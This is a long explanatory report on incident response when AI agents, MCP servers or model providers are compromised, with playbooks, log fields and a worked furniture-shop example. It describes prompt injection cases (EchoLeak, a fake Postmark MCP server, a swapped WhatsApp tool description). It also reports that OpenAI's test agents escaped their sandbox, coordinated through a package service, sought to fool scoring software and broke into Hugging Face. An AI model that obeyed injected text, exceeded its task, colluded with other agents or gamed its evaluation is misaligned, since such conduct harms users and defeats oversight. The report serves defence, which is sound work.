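# Incident response when AI agents, MCP servers or model providers are compromised

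## The three kinds of incident and what a response playbook is

Incident response is the work an organisation does when someone has broken into its computer systems, misused them or put them out of action. Staff find out what happened, stop the harm, repair what they can and tell the people affected. Most security teams have procedures for ransomware, fraudulent email and stolen cloud accounts. In *When the Playbook Breaks*, the Deloitte consultants Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) judge that very few teams have written down what they would do if they discovered that an attacker had been manipulating one of their AI assistants for three weeks.

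An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. If asked about an unpaid invoice, a chatbot writes an answer, whereas an agent may search the mailbox, look up the supplier in the accounts system and send a reply. To do this, the agent needs a model, which usually runs on another company's computers, and connections to business software. Those connections increasingly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. An attacker can therefore reach the same workflow by three routes, each of which calls for a different response: the agent itself, a server that supplies its tools, or the company that runs its model.

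### One request, step by step

An employee in accounts might ask an agent why a supplier hasn't been paid yet and tell it to reply to the supplier. The employee types this into an application such as a desktop assistant, which is called the host in MCP. The host sends a prompt to the model provider, the company that runs the model. The prompt contains the employee's words, the organisation's standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so it returns a tool call, a structured request such as "search the mailbox for invoice 4471". The host either acts on the request immediately or asks the employee to approve it first.

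To act on it, the host uses an MCP client, a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one MCP server. The server is the program that offers the tools, and it may run on the employee's laptop, in the organisation's own data centre or at another company. It receives the call, queries the mail system or the accounts database and returns the result, which the host adds to the next prompt. The model then picks the next action, and the loop continues until the task is done. An agentic workflow consists of the agent and its instructions, tools, credentials, memory and approval steps.

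| Step | Credential in use | What the organisation takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Employee to host | The employee's login | The request really comes from the employee |
| Host to model provider | The organisation's API key | The provider runs the model it names, returns the answers unaltered and keeps the prompts private |
| MCP client to MCP server | Often a token, sometimes nothing | The tool descriptions are honest and still match what someone once approved |
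| MCP server to business system | A token or service account that the server holds | The action is one the employee wanted |
| Result back to the model | None | The emails, documents and web pages in the result contain no hostile instructions |

Most of these keys and tokens are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), points out that authorisation in MCP is optional and that the core specification does not require tokens to expire or rotate. A thief who copies a token may be able to use it until somebody cancels it. The NSA adds that a server can often change what it does after users have approved it, without needing new approval.

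The last row of the table involves indirect prompt injection. A language model receives instructions and data as one run of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a direct injection, the attacker types a hostile instruction into the system. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, explains that in an indirect injection the attacker plants the instruction in content the system will read later, such as a web page, a PDF or an email. If the supplier's email contains a line telling AI assistants to forward recent bank statements to an outside address, the model may act on it as though the employee had asked. The employee may never see the line, because an attacker can make it invisible. Attackers can also plant instructions in tool descriptions, because the model reads those too.

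### The three incidents

Agentic workflow abuse occurs when an organisation's own agent is made to act, or drifts into acting, outside what its owner authorised. The software may be working exactly as built. An attacker may need only an email, as with EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to OWASP, the researchers got an email past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts by wording it as if for a human reader, and the email could make Copilot send out sensitive data through a link without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and no customer was a victim. An agent can also drift without an attacker. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they force restarts.

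In the second kind of incident, an attacker controls an MCP server, its code or its credentials. The response depends on whether the organisation runs the server itself, because only the operator can rebuild it and inspect its disks. The security company UpGuard recounts that in September 2025 researchers exposed a package that impersonated the MCP server of Postmark, an email service, and secretly sent a blind copy of users' emails elsewhere. A malicious server can also expose data held by another server. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server alongside a legitimate one for WhatsApp, and the malicious server's tool descriptions steered the client into exposing messages from the legitimate one. The malicious server had shown a harmless instruction at installation and switched to the hostile one after its second use, so a review at installation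 would have found nothing wrong.

The third kind is a breach at the model provider. An intruder may steal what customers sent, such as prompts, files and keys, or tamper with the model so that its answers are no longer safe to act on. Standard guidance already covers a similar incident, in which an attacker obtains administrative credentials at a software-as-a-service company and puts every customer's data at risk. At a model provider, that data could include the supplier's email, the accounts entries that the agent looked up and the text of the agent's reply.

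These definitions classify incidents by cause, which is rarely what a responder sees first. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. At first this would look like a misbehaving agent. Disabling the agent would stop the payments, but any other agent that used the compromised tool would still be exposed.

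An organisation's ordinary intrusion procedures apply when an attacker uses an AI agent of their own. The intruder works faster than a person could, and the victim has no agent to switch off and no prompt log to read. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists AI-assisted phishing, malware and fraud under misuse, separately from attacks on an organisation's AI systems. (CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry project under the standards body OASIS.) An incident can belong to both categories, as when an attacker's agent breaks into an organisation's MCP server, but the playbook still depends on what the attacker has compromised.

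OWASP defines an "AI incident" much more broadly. Its examples include Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers, and the airline lost a tribunal case over it. Nobody had attacked or redirected the chatbot, and revoking a credential or isolating a server would not have corrected its answer.

### What a playbook contains

A playbook sets out the steps people should take in a particular scenario. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) places playbooks below an organisation's policy, which determines, for example, who has the authority to shut down a system. The document is revision 3 of Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standard reference in the field.

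The previous revision, from 2012, drew incident response as a circle: preparation, then detection and analysis, then containment, eradication and recovery, then a review that fed the next round of preparation. That suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could usually finish in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and the new revision spreads the work over six functions:

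- Govern: set policy, roles and expectations, including those for suppliers.
- Identify: know what the organisation has and what risks it runs.
- Protect: put safeguards in place.
- Detect: find and analyse possible attacks.
- Respond: act on an incident.
- Recover: restore the systems and operations that it affected.

The first three functions are ongoing and support the response, while the last three are the response itself. People share lessons from every function as soon as they learn them, so that the other functions can improve. For the invoice agent, "govern" includes deciding who may switch it off on a Sunday, and "identify" includes knowing which MCP servers it uses and which company runs its model.

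Nelson and colleagues deliberately leave out detailed instructions for handling an incident. Such details, they argue, change too often and vary too much between technologies for one fixed publication. Somebody else has to write the steps for AI systems, and CoSAI offers a template with six parts:

- Incident type: a clear description of the incident that the playbook addresses.
- Detection: the alerts and reporting channels through which staff would learn of it.
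- Triage and severity: criteria for judging how serious it is, and whom to notify.
- Containment: a checklist of immediate actions that stop further harm before anyone has removed the cause.
- Eradication and recovery: the technical steps that remove the cause, along with everything the attacker left behind, and restore service.
- Communication: message templates, approved in advance, for people inside and outside the organisation.

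The division between containment and eradication matters for agents because a responder can disable an agent's mail tool in a minute and still leave a planted instruction in the agent's memory, where it can affect the next session.

CoSAI also supplies six sample playbooks in CACAO, a format for security workflows that people or software can carry out. They cover poisoned training data, prompt injection through several channels, two kinds of attack on an agent's memory or reference documents, false tags in a document collection, and the theft of cloud credentials by tricking a server into requesting them. The samples are less detailed than the template. CoSAI (2025) said when it announced the framework that every playbook includes containment steps and recovery procedures, but the one for training data ends once a person has reviewed the suspicious records. The prompt injection playbook has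 a branch for indirect injection, in which the hostile text is in retrieved content. Its steps are to filter or re-rank the document, alert the security team and log the event. None of these steps pauses the agent, cancels its tokens or checks what it has already done. That may be enough for a system that only answers questions, but an agent could have sent the bank statements before anyone filtered the email.

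### What carries over from ordinary response, and what fails

Much of ordinary incident response still applies. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance advises organisations to handle AI security inside their existing security frameworks, and Meghnagi and colleagues likewise see no need to rebuild a response programme from scratch. A clear chain of command, severity levels, copies of evidence made before anyone changes a system, quick replacement of stolen keys and regular rehearsals are as useful here as in any other incident. However, three working assumptions of ordinary incident response do not hold here.

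The first assumption is that a fault will repeat. Microsoft describes an ordinary investigation as one where responders replay what happened, find the defect, patch it, and confirm the fix with the same input. A language model may respond differently to the same prompt each time, so investigators have to reconstruct events from logs. CoSAI advises keeping the model's raw output because it may not be reproducible. This variation also makes fixes harder to test. If an injected instruction succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, ten tests in a row will come back clean about 35% of the time (0.9^10) even when the fix has done nothing. It takes 29 clean tests to bring that chance below 5%.

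An abused agent breaks the second assumption, that harmful actions look unauthorised, because it uses its own valid credentials on systems it is supposed to use. In the procurement case, the audit logs looked legitimate, which delayed detection. Meghnagi and colleagues make the same point about a chatbot that an attacker has manipulated into revealing another customer's data, which looks like any other successful request on the network. Reading a mailbox and sending an email are both normal for the invoice agent, so the problem is visible only when someone compares the whole sequence of actions with the task the employee gave. This also changes how responders measure the damage. Meghnagi and colleagues advise them to ask what the compromised session could have reached, as well as what the attacker is known to have done.

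The third assumption is that the organisation has the evidence it needs. It may hold the host's records on its own machines, but the provider has its own logs of the prompts, and an outside company may run the MCP server. The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep minimal logs or none. CoSAI's division of duties makes providers responsible for securing the infrastructure that runs the model, and customers responsible for detecting incidents. That division works when an agent is abused, but a customer can hardly detect a theft from a database it cannot see, and will usually depend on the provider to report it. Nelson and colleagues recommend agreeing by contract, before an incident, who does what, who shares what information with whom, and whether a provider may shut down a service on the customer's behalf.

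### The playbooks that are missing

None of CoSAI's six samples deals with a compromised MCP server or a breached model provider. The framework dates from 27 October 2025 (its approval line misprints the year as 2026), so someone could have covered these cases since then.

OWASP's guide, published that July, already gave a partial answer for model providers. Its short chapter on attacks on third-party providers advises customers to revoke or replace the affected API keys, suspend traffic until they can trust the provider again, recheck every output from the period of the compromise and press the provider for a root-cause report. These steps are sensible, and customers could adopt them today. The chapter is weaker on detection, because much of its advice there concerns changes in a model's answers, which the theft of stored prompts would not cause.

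A search found no response playbook for MCP servers from CoSAI, OWASP, NIST or the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their publications since 2025 are mostly about prevention. The newest item on CoSAI's *Security Guidance* page in April 2026 was a guide to MCP security from January, and OWASP has added a guide to developing secure MCP servers. NIST's *Incident Response* page showed nothing later than the 2025 revision. CISA co-wrote the agentic AI guidance of May 2026, which has chapters on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents but none devoted to incident response. The NSA's paper of the same month, the most detailed of these on MCP, covers hardening, logging and scanning for exposed servers, but not what to do once a server is compromised. The training company Practical DevSecOps has published an MCP response playbook, which tells responders to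 capture the agent's session while it is still running, because most MCP deployments do not keep that content afterwards.

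## What to have in place before an incident

When an attacker takes control of an MCP server, responders need to know which agents use it, what those agents can do and who may disconnect the server. Microsoft's *Create AI Incident Response Playbooks in Sentinel*, a guide for customers of its security monitoring product, advises organisations to write AI-specific playbooks before an AI system goes live, because analysts without them improvise steps that vary from one incident to the next. Its examples of containment are revoking an agent's credentials, quarantining the endpoint through which software reaches a model, and pulling the full history of prompts and responses. These steps all depend on earlier work, such as giving each agent credentials that no other workflow uses, so that revoking them doesn't disrupt other workflows, and keeping a log of prompts and responses.

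### An inventory that starts from the agent

CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) calls for a central inventory of MCP servers that gives the version, owner and purpose of each, and for automated scans to find servers that nobody approved. A responder also has to work outwards from an agent to everything it touches. For each agent, the inventory should therefore give:

- its purpose, its owner and a deputy who can answer when the owner is away
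- the identity it acts under and every credential it uses, with what each one opens, when it expires and how to cancel it
- its MCP servers, with their versions, locations and operators
- its model provider and model version, and any intermediary, such as a gateway or reseller, that sees prompts or keys on the way
- its persistent state, which is whatever outlasts a session and can influence later ones, such as memory, instruction files and search indexes
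- the systems it can change, the limits on those changes and the actions that need a person's approval

Package versions matter because a security warning often applies only to certain releases. Workflows also need separate identities. If three workflows share one service account, the logs will show all their actions under the same name, and disabling that account will stop all three.

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) recommends that organisations record the autonomy level of any agent at L3 or above and review it every quarter. The scale runs from L0, where the software only provides information, to L5, where an agent makes decisions across several domains and people review them afterwards. At L3, an agent acts within guardrails while a person watches. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance also recommends a software bill of materials for each agentic workflow,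 according to the trade publication TechInformed. This detailed list of software components helps staff check whether they run a package with a known flaw, but it doesn't show what the agent can do, such as issue refunds.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an online furniture shop runs a support agent that answers customers' tickets day and night. The agent has four connections.

| Connection | Who runs it | Data that passes through it | What the agent can do with it unapproved |
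|---|---|---|---|
| Helpdesk server | The helpdesk vendor | Tickets, attachments, email addresses | Reply to customers |
| Orders server | The shop | Orders, names, home addresses | Refund up to £50, at most 60 times an hour; change delivery addresses |
| Policy search server | The shop, using an open-source package | Search queries, returns and delivery policies | Search |
| Model, reached through a gateway | The model provider and a gateway company | Every prompt and answer | Nothing directly, but the model's answers contain all the tool calls |

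To work out what a compromised connection would expose, staff first list what its operator holds, what its credentials give access to and what the agent sends to it. They then add anything a hostile reply from it could make the agent do through the other three connections.

| If this fails | Data exposed | Actions exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Helpdesk server | All tickets and attachments, and any order that a false ticket can make the agent look up | Replies in the shop's name, refunds, address changes |
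| Orders server | Every order and address that the server's account can read | Refunds and address changes, possibly without the £50 limit, and misleading replies |
| Policy search server | Search queries, and any ticket or order data that a hostile result can make the agent put into one | Replies, refunds, address changes |
| Model or gateway | All prompts and answers that either company handled or stored, and the API key | Any tool call that needs no approval |

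The agent reads the policy search server's results, so a hostile result could lead to the same refunds as a false ticket. An ordinary risk review might still put this server last, because it holds nothing confidential and can't change anything. The inventory should also record which system enforces each limit. If the orders server enforces the £50 limit, an attacker who controls that server can remove the limit, whereas one in the payment system behind it would hold. The agent's notes on returning customers belong on every list, because hostile text from any of the four connections could end up in them.

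With the limits in place, the agent can pay out up to £3,000 an hour. If nobody is authorised to stop it between 8pm and 8am, the shop could lose £36,000.

### The log record, field by field

CoSAI's incident response framework lists twelve log fields. These eight do most of the work in an investigation:

| Field | What it holds | What a responder can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The time of each step | The order of events across several services |
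| Identity | The person or machine account that acted | Whose access to cancel |
| Prompt | The text sent to the model | What the agent was working from |
| Answer | The model's raw output | What the model asked for |
| Model name and version | The model that answered | Whether someone swapped the model |
| Retrieved documents | The documents fetched for the prompt | Where hostile text may have come from |
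| Tool calls | Every tool the agent used | What the agent did |
| Trace or session identifier | A label shared by all records of one task | Which records belong together |

The other four fields (token usage, response time, confidence score and measures of drift) mainly help responders notice that something is wrong. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's guidance on AI incidents suggests several additions, including the version of the system prompt, whether a person approved each tool call, how much data the call returned, and changes such as wider permissions or a newly enabled connector. The amount of data is easy to record and can point to a problem before anyone reads the text. For example, a lookup that normally returns one order deserves attention if it suddenly returns 40,000.

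For MCP, the log also needs the description of every tool as the server presented it in that session, the exact arguments of each tool call and the full result. Staff need to store each version of a description only once if they log its hash in every session. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text changes. In the WhatsApp demonstration that the NSA describes, a log of hashes would have shown in which session the malicious server changed its description. (Whether the agent should accept a changed description at all is a separate question of approval.) CoSAI's MCP guide recommends logging tools, parameters and the prompt behind each call at the host, the client and the server. It also suggests a gateway between clients and servers so that each component doesn't need its own logging system.

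Even a complete log of this kind doesn't record what a server does after the agent calls it. The fake Postmark server added a hidden recipient to each email after the agent had handed it over. The agent's log would have shown a normal request to send an email and a normal confirmation, and the extra recipient would have appeared only in the mail service's records. Responders therefore also need the logs of the business systems behind each server, and the inventory should list where those logs are and who can open them.

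### Full text, privacy and cost

Many organisations would prefer to log only metadata, such as times, tool names and account names. For the furniture shop, the metadata might show that at 02:14 the support agent refunded £50 on order 88213 and that the call succeeded. It would look the same whether the customer's chair had arrived broken or an instruction hidden in an attachment had triggered the refund. To find out which happened, a responder needs a saved copy of the text the agent read, because an attacker may since have edited the web page or deleted the ticket. Network equipment can't replace that copy. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, notes that traditional firewalls cannot inspect the intent behind an MCP message.

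The main drawback of full logging is that it creates a second copy of sensitive data, which is a bigger problem than the disk space. Suppose the shop's agent handles 2,000 tickets a day with ten model calls each, and each prompt takes up 80 kilobytes because it repeats the conversation so far. The logs would grow by 1.6 gigabytes a day, or 144 gigabytes over 90 days. Plain storage for this is cheap, though products that index logs for searching can cost much more. The logs would contain customers' complaints, addresses and attachments, along with any password a customer pasted into a ticket and any key that a tool returned by mistake. A thief who got into the log store would get much of what a breach at the model provider would expose.

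As a compromise, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests storing either a redacted prompt or a hash of the prompt with metadata. A redacted prompt is much better for investigating prompt injection, because responders can't recover an unknown instruction from a hash. They can only use it to confirm that the agent received a text they already have. However, a redaction filter that masks every email address would also hide the outside address the agent sent the data to. Replacing each address with a consistent code and storing the key separately is safer.

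A workable arrangement is to keep a redacted store that analysts search every day and an encrypted store that holds the full text for a shorter period. Two people must agree to open the encrypted store during an incident. Before writing to either store, software should replace each known password or key with an identifier, so that responders know which credential to cancel.

The organisation should keep the full text long enough to cover the likely delay in discovering an attack and the time needed to copy the evidence. In the three-week manipulation that Meghnagi and colleagues imagine, if logs were deleted after 14 days, the first week would be gone by the end of the attack. CoSAI advises setting retention targets when designing the system. Staff also need a way to suspend deletion as soon as they suspect an incident. Privacy law may require a shorter retention period. In its responsibility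 framework, CoSAI warns that an agent's session history may count as a record under data regulations, and advises the organisation to decide in advance whether its retention schedules apply.

### Keeping logs and stop controls out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit files may be able to edit its own log. CoSAI's MCP guide explains that a local MCP server typically runs with the same privileges as the application that started it. A hostile server can therefore usually change any log file that the employee's account can change. An agent can also delete logs without an attacker's involvement, for example when someone tells it to free up disk space.

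The host should send each record directly to a store that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent's account alter or delete old ones. CoSAI recommends unalterable records of actions and authorisations, and gives the example of the identity provider. This service issues tokens and can keep its own record of who asked for access. Because the agent doesn't write that record, investigators can check the other records against it.

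Staff also need a way to stop an agent that doesn't rely on the agent obeying. Typing "stop" into the chat only gives the model more text, which it may not follow. MCP offers no independent safeguard, since its specification leaves consent and tool safety to hosts, clients and servers, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), calls for an isolated control interface with higher privileges that keeps working when the AI system misbehaves. At the furniture shop, this could be an administrator's console from which staff shut down the program that runs the agent and cancel its tokens, using an account whose password the agent never handles. They need to do both, because shutting down the program doesn't disable a token that an attacker has copied, and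 cancelling the tokens leaves a program running that may still be sending customers' data to the model.

### Who may act without asking

CoSAI's incident response framework includes a sample matrix of duties. "Responsible" means doing the work, and "accountable" means having the final say.

| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
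| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Technical investigation | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take a model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| External communications | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
| Post-mortem report | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

CoSAI tells organisations to adapt the matrix, and for agents they will have to, because it has no row for stopping an agent, cutting off an MCP server or cancelling a key. A company that rents its model can't take the model offline, only stop sending requests to it. If staff must consult the legal team before stopping an agent, the agent may keep issuing refunds until a lawyer is available.

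The newer responsibility framework from CoSAI comes closer, with an example of five tiers of human intervention. After a minor threshold breach, software gives soft guidance automatically. Operations staff have five minutes to redirect an agent that approaches a boundary, and senior operations staff have one minute to pause an agent that has broken a policy. After a safety violation, the incident commander has ten seconds to halt the agent. The top tier is an emergency shutdown, which the head of security or another executive orders immediately. The most senior people therefore have the least time to respond, and they are the hardest to reach at night. Ten seconds is realistic only if software stops the agent under a rule that the commander approved beforehand. However, an attacker who learns what triggers the rule could shut down the support desk at will.

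It makes more sense to assign authority according to how easily the organisation can undo the action. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises that containment should be reversible and should stop ongoing harm first. If a step is reversible, the person on duty can take it, and the approval can come before anyone switches the system back on. For the shop, the rules might be:

| Action | Who may do it alone | What needs approval |
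|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Anyone on the support or security shift | Restarting it |
| Cut off an MCP server for all agents | The security analyst on duty | Reconnecting it |
| Suspend a model provider and cancel its keys | The security analyst on duty | Resuming traffic, or ending the contract |

An unnecessary stop would delay some of the shop's replies. A hospital whose agents route urgent messages might reasonably require a second person to approve suspending the provider, and should then make sure two people are always on duty.

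### Dividing the work with vendors

Under CoSAI's basic division of responsibilities, providers are responsible for the model's robustness, safety training, standard guardrails and infrastructure. Customers are responsible for detecting incidents, managing prompts and other context, filtering in their own applications and monitoring compliance. The CoSAI framework of May 2026 goes further and says that every activity should have exactly one accountable party. In its example, a prompt injection makes a customer-facing chatbot reveal personal data. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting its known weaknesses, and the platform provider for keeping customers' systems apart. The application developer is accountable for guardrails and for giving the chatbot access to the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying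 the data, deciding what the chatbot may access and having a response procedure. The furniture shop built its own agent, so it would be both the application developer and the deploying organisation.

The framework doesn't quite keep to its own rule. Its table of who is accountable for each kind of prompt lists retrieved documents on a managed platform as "Shared". Retrieved documents are a main route for indirect prompt injection, so customers on such a platform should settle who is accountable for them in the contract.

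A contract also has to supply what CoSAI's framework doesn't cover. The framework explicitly leaves the consequences of an accountable party's failure to regulation, contracts and governance policy. Its list of minimum evidence to obtain from vendors includes incident response commitments for cloud and platform providers but not for model providers. A model provider that hosts its own model fits both categories, so customers should ask it for those commitments too.

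The contract should state which logs the vendor keeps and for how long, how quickly it will hand them over, and that it will suspend deletion on request. A model provider that promises zero data retention agrees not to store prompts and answers, which leaves less for a thief to take but also no second copy to fill gaps in the customer's own logs. The vendor should have to notify the customer within a fixed number of hours of suspecting a breach, since confirmation can take weeks. The notice should name the affected accounts and keys and the period involved. The contract should also give each side a contact who can be reached at night, and the same terms should bind any gateway or reseller between the customer and the vendor.

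Small customers usually have to accept a vendor's standard terms, but they can still write down what the vendor promises in them, keep their own copies of prompts and answers, and make sure they can replace every key without the vendor's help.

### Exercises for the three incidents

CoSAI recommends discussion exercises every quarter, along with hands-on drills in which staff analyse logs, test containment and measure response times. How often to test the stop control depends on the agent's autonomy. CoSAI's responsibility framework recommends a documented test every quarter for agents at L2 and L3. At L4 and L5, where people handle only exceptions or review decisions afterwards, the test should be monthly or after each deployment. The shop's agent issues refunds at night with nobody watching, which puts it at L4.

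| Incident | How to stage it | What to time | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An abused agent | Put a harmless hidden instruction in a test ticket, asking for a refund on a dummy order | First wrong tool call to alert; alert to stop; stop to a full list of the agent's actions | A tool call succeeds after the stop, an old token still works, or the log lacks the hidden text |
| A compromised MCP server | Change a tool description on a test copy of the server | Time to name every agent that uses the server; time to block it for all of them; time to replace the credentials it held | An agent missing from the inventory still connects, or nobody can produce the earlier description |
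| A breached model provider | Send the published security contact a mock notice, on a Friday evening, that someone has stolen 30 days of prompts | Time until a person reads it; time to replace all keys; time to list whose data the prompts contained | The notice sits in an unread mailbox, an old key still works, or an unlisted program stops because it relied on that key |

Staff should run the first two exercises on test systems with dummy data. The third can start with an alert from a canary token, a fake secret whose use reveals a leak. If the plan relies on a fallback model, the exercise should include switching to it.

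The shop can use the inventory to set its time limits. At one £50 refund a minute, a stop that takes 15 minutes costs at most £750, and the owner can decide whether that is acceptable. Staff can learn little from one good result about whether a model will resist an injected instruction. A stop control, however, should work every time, so it fails the test if it fails once.

### Japan's AI Incident Response System

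Japan's AI Safety Institute published its plan for an AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS) in January 2026. The institute judges an organisation's readiness by observability, meaning how well staff can see what an AI system is doing and why, and controllability, meaning how far they can limit the effects. It calls having neither an unmanaged situation. Staff who can see a problem but can't intervene have limited control, while those who can intervene but can't see the cause tend to shut down far more than necessary.

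In one of the institute's hypothetical cases, a company's planning agent reads an external report containing a hidden instruction and ships goods in the middle of the night. The model's developer says the model is normal, and the agent's supplier reports an unexpected command. The company has no useful records, so it never finds the cause and goes back to planning by hand. Better logs and a contract giving the company access to its suppliers' records would address much of this.

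AI-IRS has the same foundations as CoSAI's advice, but it lets software make more of the decision. A central store describes the system's models, data, tools, agents and memory, and how they depend on one another. A second component runs alongside the AI system and holds a register of containment measures prepared in advance. Another AI between them, the "Incident Judge", infers the cause of an anomaly and chooses the smallest measure that will contain it, such as blocking one outside service while the rest keeps running. In one of the scenarios, the response finishes before any person intervenes.

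This would be faster than waking an incident commander, and a business wouldn't have to shut down a whole system over one bad document. However, the judge has to read the same hostile text that misled the agent, and CoSAI warns that AI tools for analysing incidents can themselves become targets. The smallest measure is also right only if the judge has found the true cause. At the furniture shop, a judge that blamed the orders server for a run of false refunds would stop the refunds, but a hostile policy search server could keep influencing the agent's replies to customers. The institute offers imagined scenarios as evidence and leaves implementation guides for later.

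The register of containment measures is useful even without the judge. The shop could add two columns to its inventory, one with a tested command for cutting each connection and one with the names of the people who are allowed to run it.

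## The first hour: finding the source and saving evidence

At 02:40 on a Sunday, the furniture shop's mail monitoring raises an alert. The support agent's account has just sent 40 customers' names and home addresses to an email address that isn't in the shop's records. The analyst on duty suspends the agent, as anyone on shift may do, and then has to find where the instruction to send the email came from, because the source determines what else to cut off.

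### Six causes, in the order to check them

The unfamiliar address is the best lead. It probably entered the session in text, and the earliest record that contains it points to the cause. Searching for the address can fail if an attacker split or encoded it, or if a redaction filter masked it, so the analyst should still work through the checks below. They start with records that staff can usually open themselves and end with those that are hardest to get or interpret.

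| Question | Cause it tests | Log entry that would confirm it | Log entry that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the agent send the email? | A stolen token used without the agent | The helpdesk's access log shows the token in use from an unfamiliar machine, with no matching tool call | A tool call with the same time, recipient and text |
| 2. Did an employee's account ask for it? | A misused user account | A message from the account requesting the transfer, after a login the employee doesn't recognise | A complete session record in which no user message requests it |
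| 3. Did a tool description change? | A changed tool description | A new hash in this session, and new text telling the model to send data | Hashes that all match versions staff have reviewed |
| 4. Did the agent read an instruction to send it? | Planted content | A ticket, search result or memory note with the instruction, read before the tool call | Full copies of everything the agent read, with no such instruction |
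| 5. Did someone alter the model's answer on its way back? | An altered model answer | The provider's copy of the answer lacks the tool call that the shop received | Identical copies at both ends |
| 6. Did the agent come up with this itself? | An agent exceeding its task, with no attacker | An obstacle in a legitimate task, followed by model output that proposes the transfer as a way round it | An attacker's instruction that came before the first unauthorised step |

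A missing tool call proves little by itself because the log may have a gap, but the unfamiliar machine suggests a thief. If the log shows the tool call but with a different recipient, the analyst should suspect the MCP server, as in the Postmark case.

For the second check, someone should phone the employee, because an intruder may be reading the account's messages. A login from a familiar device doesn't prove the account is safe. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how, in August 2025, malware spread through the Nx software packages tried to launch AI coding assistants already installed on victims' computers, using options that skip approval prompts, so that they would help find sensitive files. In such a case the login is genuine, and the evidence is in the computer's record of which program started the agent.

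A new hash may only mean that the vendor has updated its tool, so somebody has to read the new text. Responders also have to search the agent's memory for planted content, because an instruction could have been there for weeks.

The analyst should request the provider's copy of the answer at the start, as it may take hours to arrive. Under zero data retention the provider may have no copy, in which case the shop can't rule out an altered answer by comparing the two. If the copies match, the answer wasn't altered between the two companies, but someone may still have tampered with the model itself.

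### A break-in with no outside attacker

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test measured how well models could exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, left messages for one another in a shared service for software packages, and reached the internet through a flaw in that service. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents used the service as a message board and about 700 joined the attack.

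A model's reasoning is worth saving where it exists, because it can point to a different motive than the commands alone. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face infers from the agents' recovered actions that they wanted to steal the test solutions. That was a reasonable guess from the commands. But METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring software. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. Many commercial models return only a summary of their reasoning, or none of it.

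The case also complicates the sixth check. Agents on the message board received requests from other agents, and METR thinks they may have taken these as instructions. An investigator with only one of these transcripts would find an outside instruction before the break-in and might conclude that an attacker had planted it. Investigators therefore need to trace who wrote the instruction as well as where the agent read it.

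OpenAI had an early chance to stop the agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged something inside the research environment that was probing other machines for open connections. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day through another flaw. The compromise of Hugging Face's production systems ran from 11 to 13 July.

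The staff on 27 June had correctly identified the source, but they still had to decide whether to let the agents keep running. OpenAI has since introduced a stricter rule for alerts from its new monitoring of models' reasoning. On-call staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The 27 June alert was real, so this rule would have led to a pause.

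### How serious is it?

OpenAI is also developing triggers for escalation based on severity, but its report doesn't set out the levels. The shop could use the scale below.

| | Low | Serious | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can still do | Nothing, because its credentials no longer work | Read data, or act with a person's approval | Send, pay, delete or reach other systems without approval |
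| Data exposed | None outside the organisation | Internal documents, or contact details of a limited number of people | Working passwords or keys, health or financial records, or a whole customer database |
| Reversibility | Staff can undo everything | Some effects are permanent but limited | Large permanent losses, such as deleted records with no backup |
| Spread | One session | Other sessions or agents that share a memory, tool or credential | Other organisations, or systems outside the workflow |

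The highest entry in any row sets the incident's level, and an unknown counts as serious until somebody has checked it. A low incident can wait until the next working day. A serious one requires waking the incident commander, and a critical one also requires cutting off every connected agent and server that might be involved.

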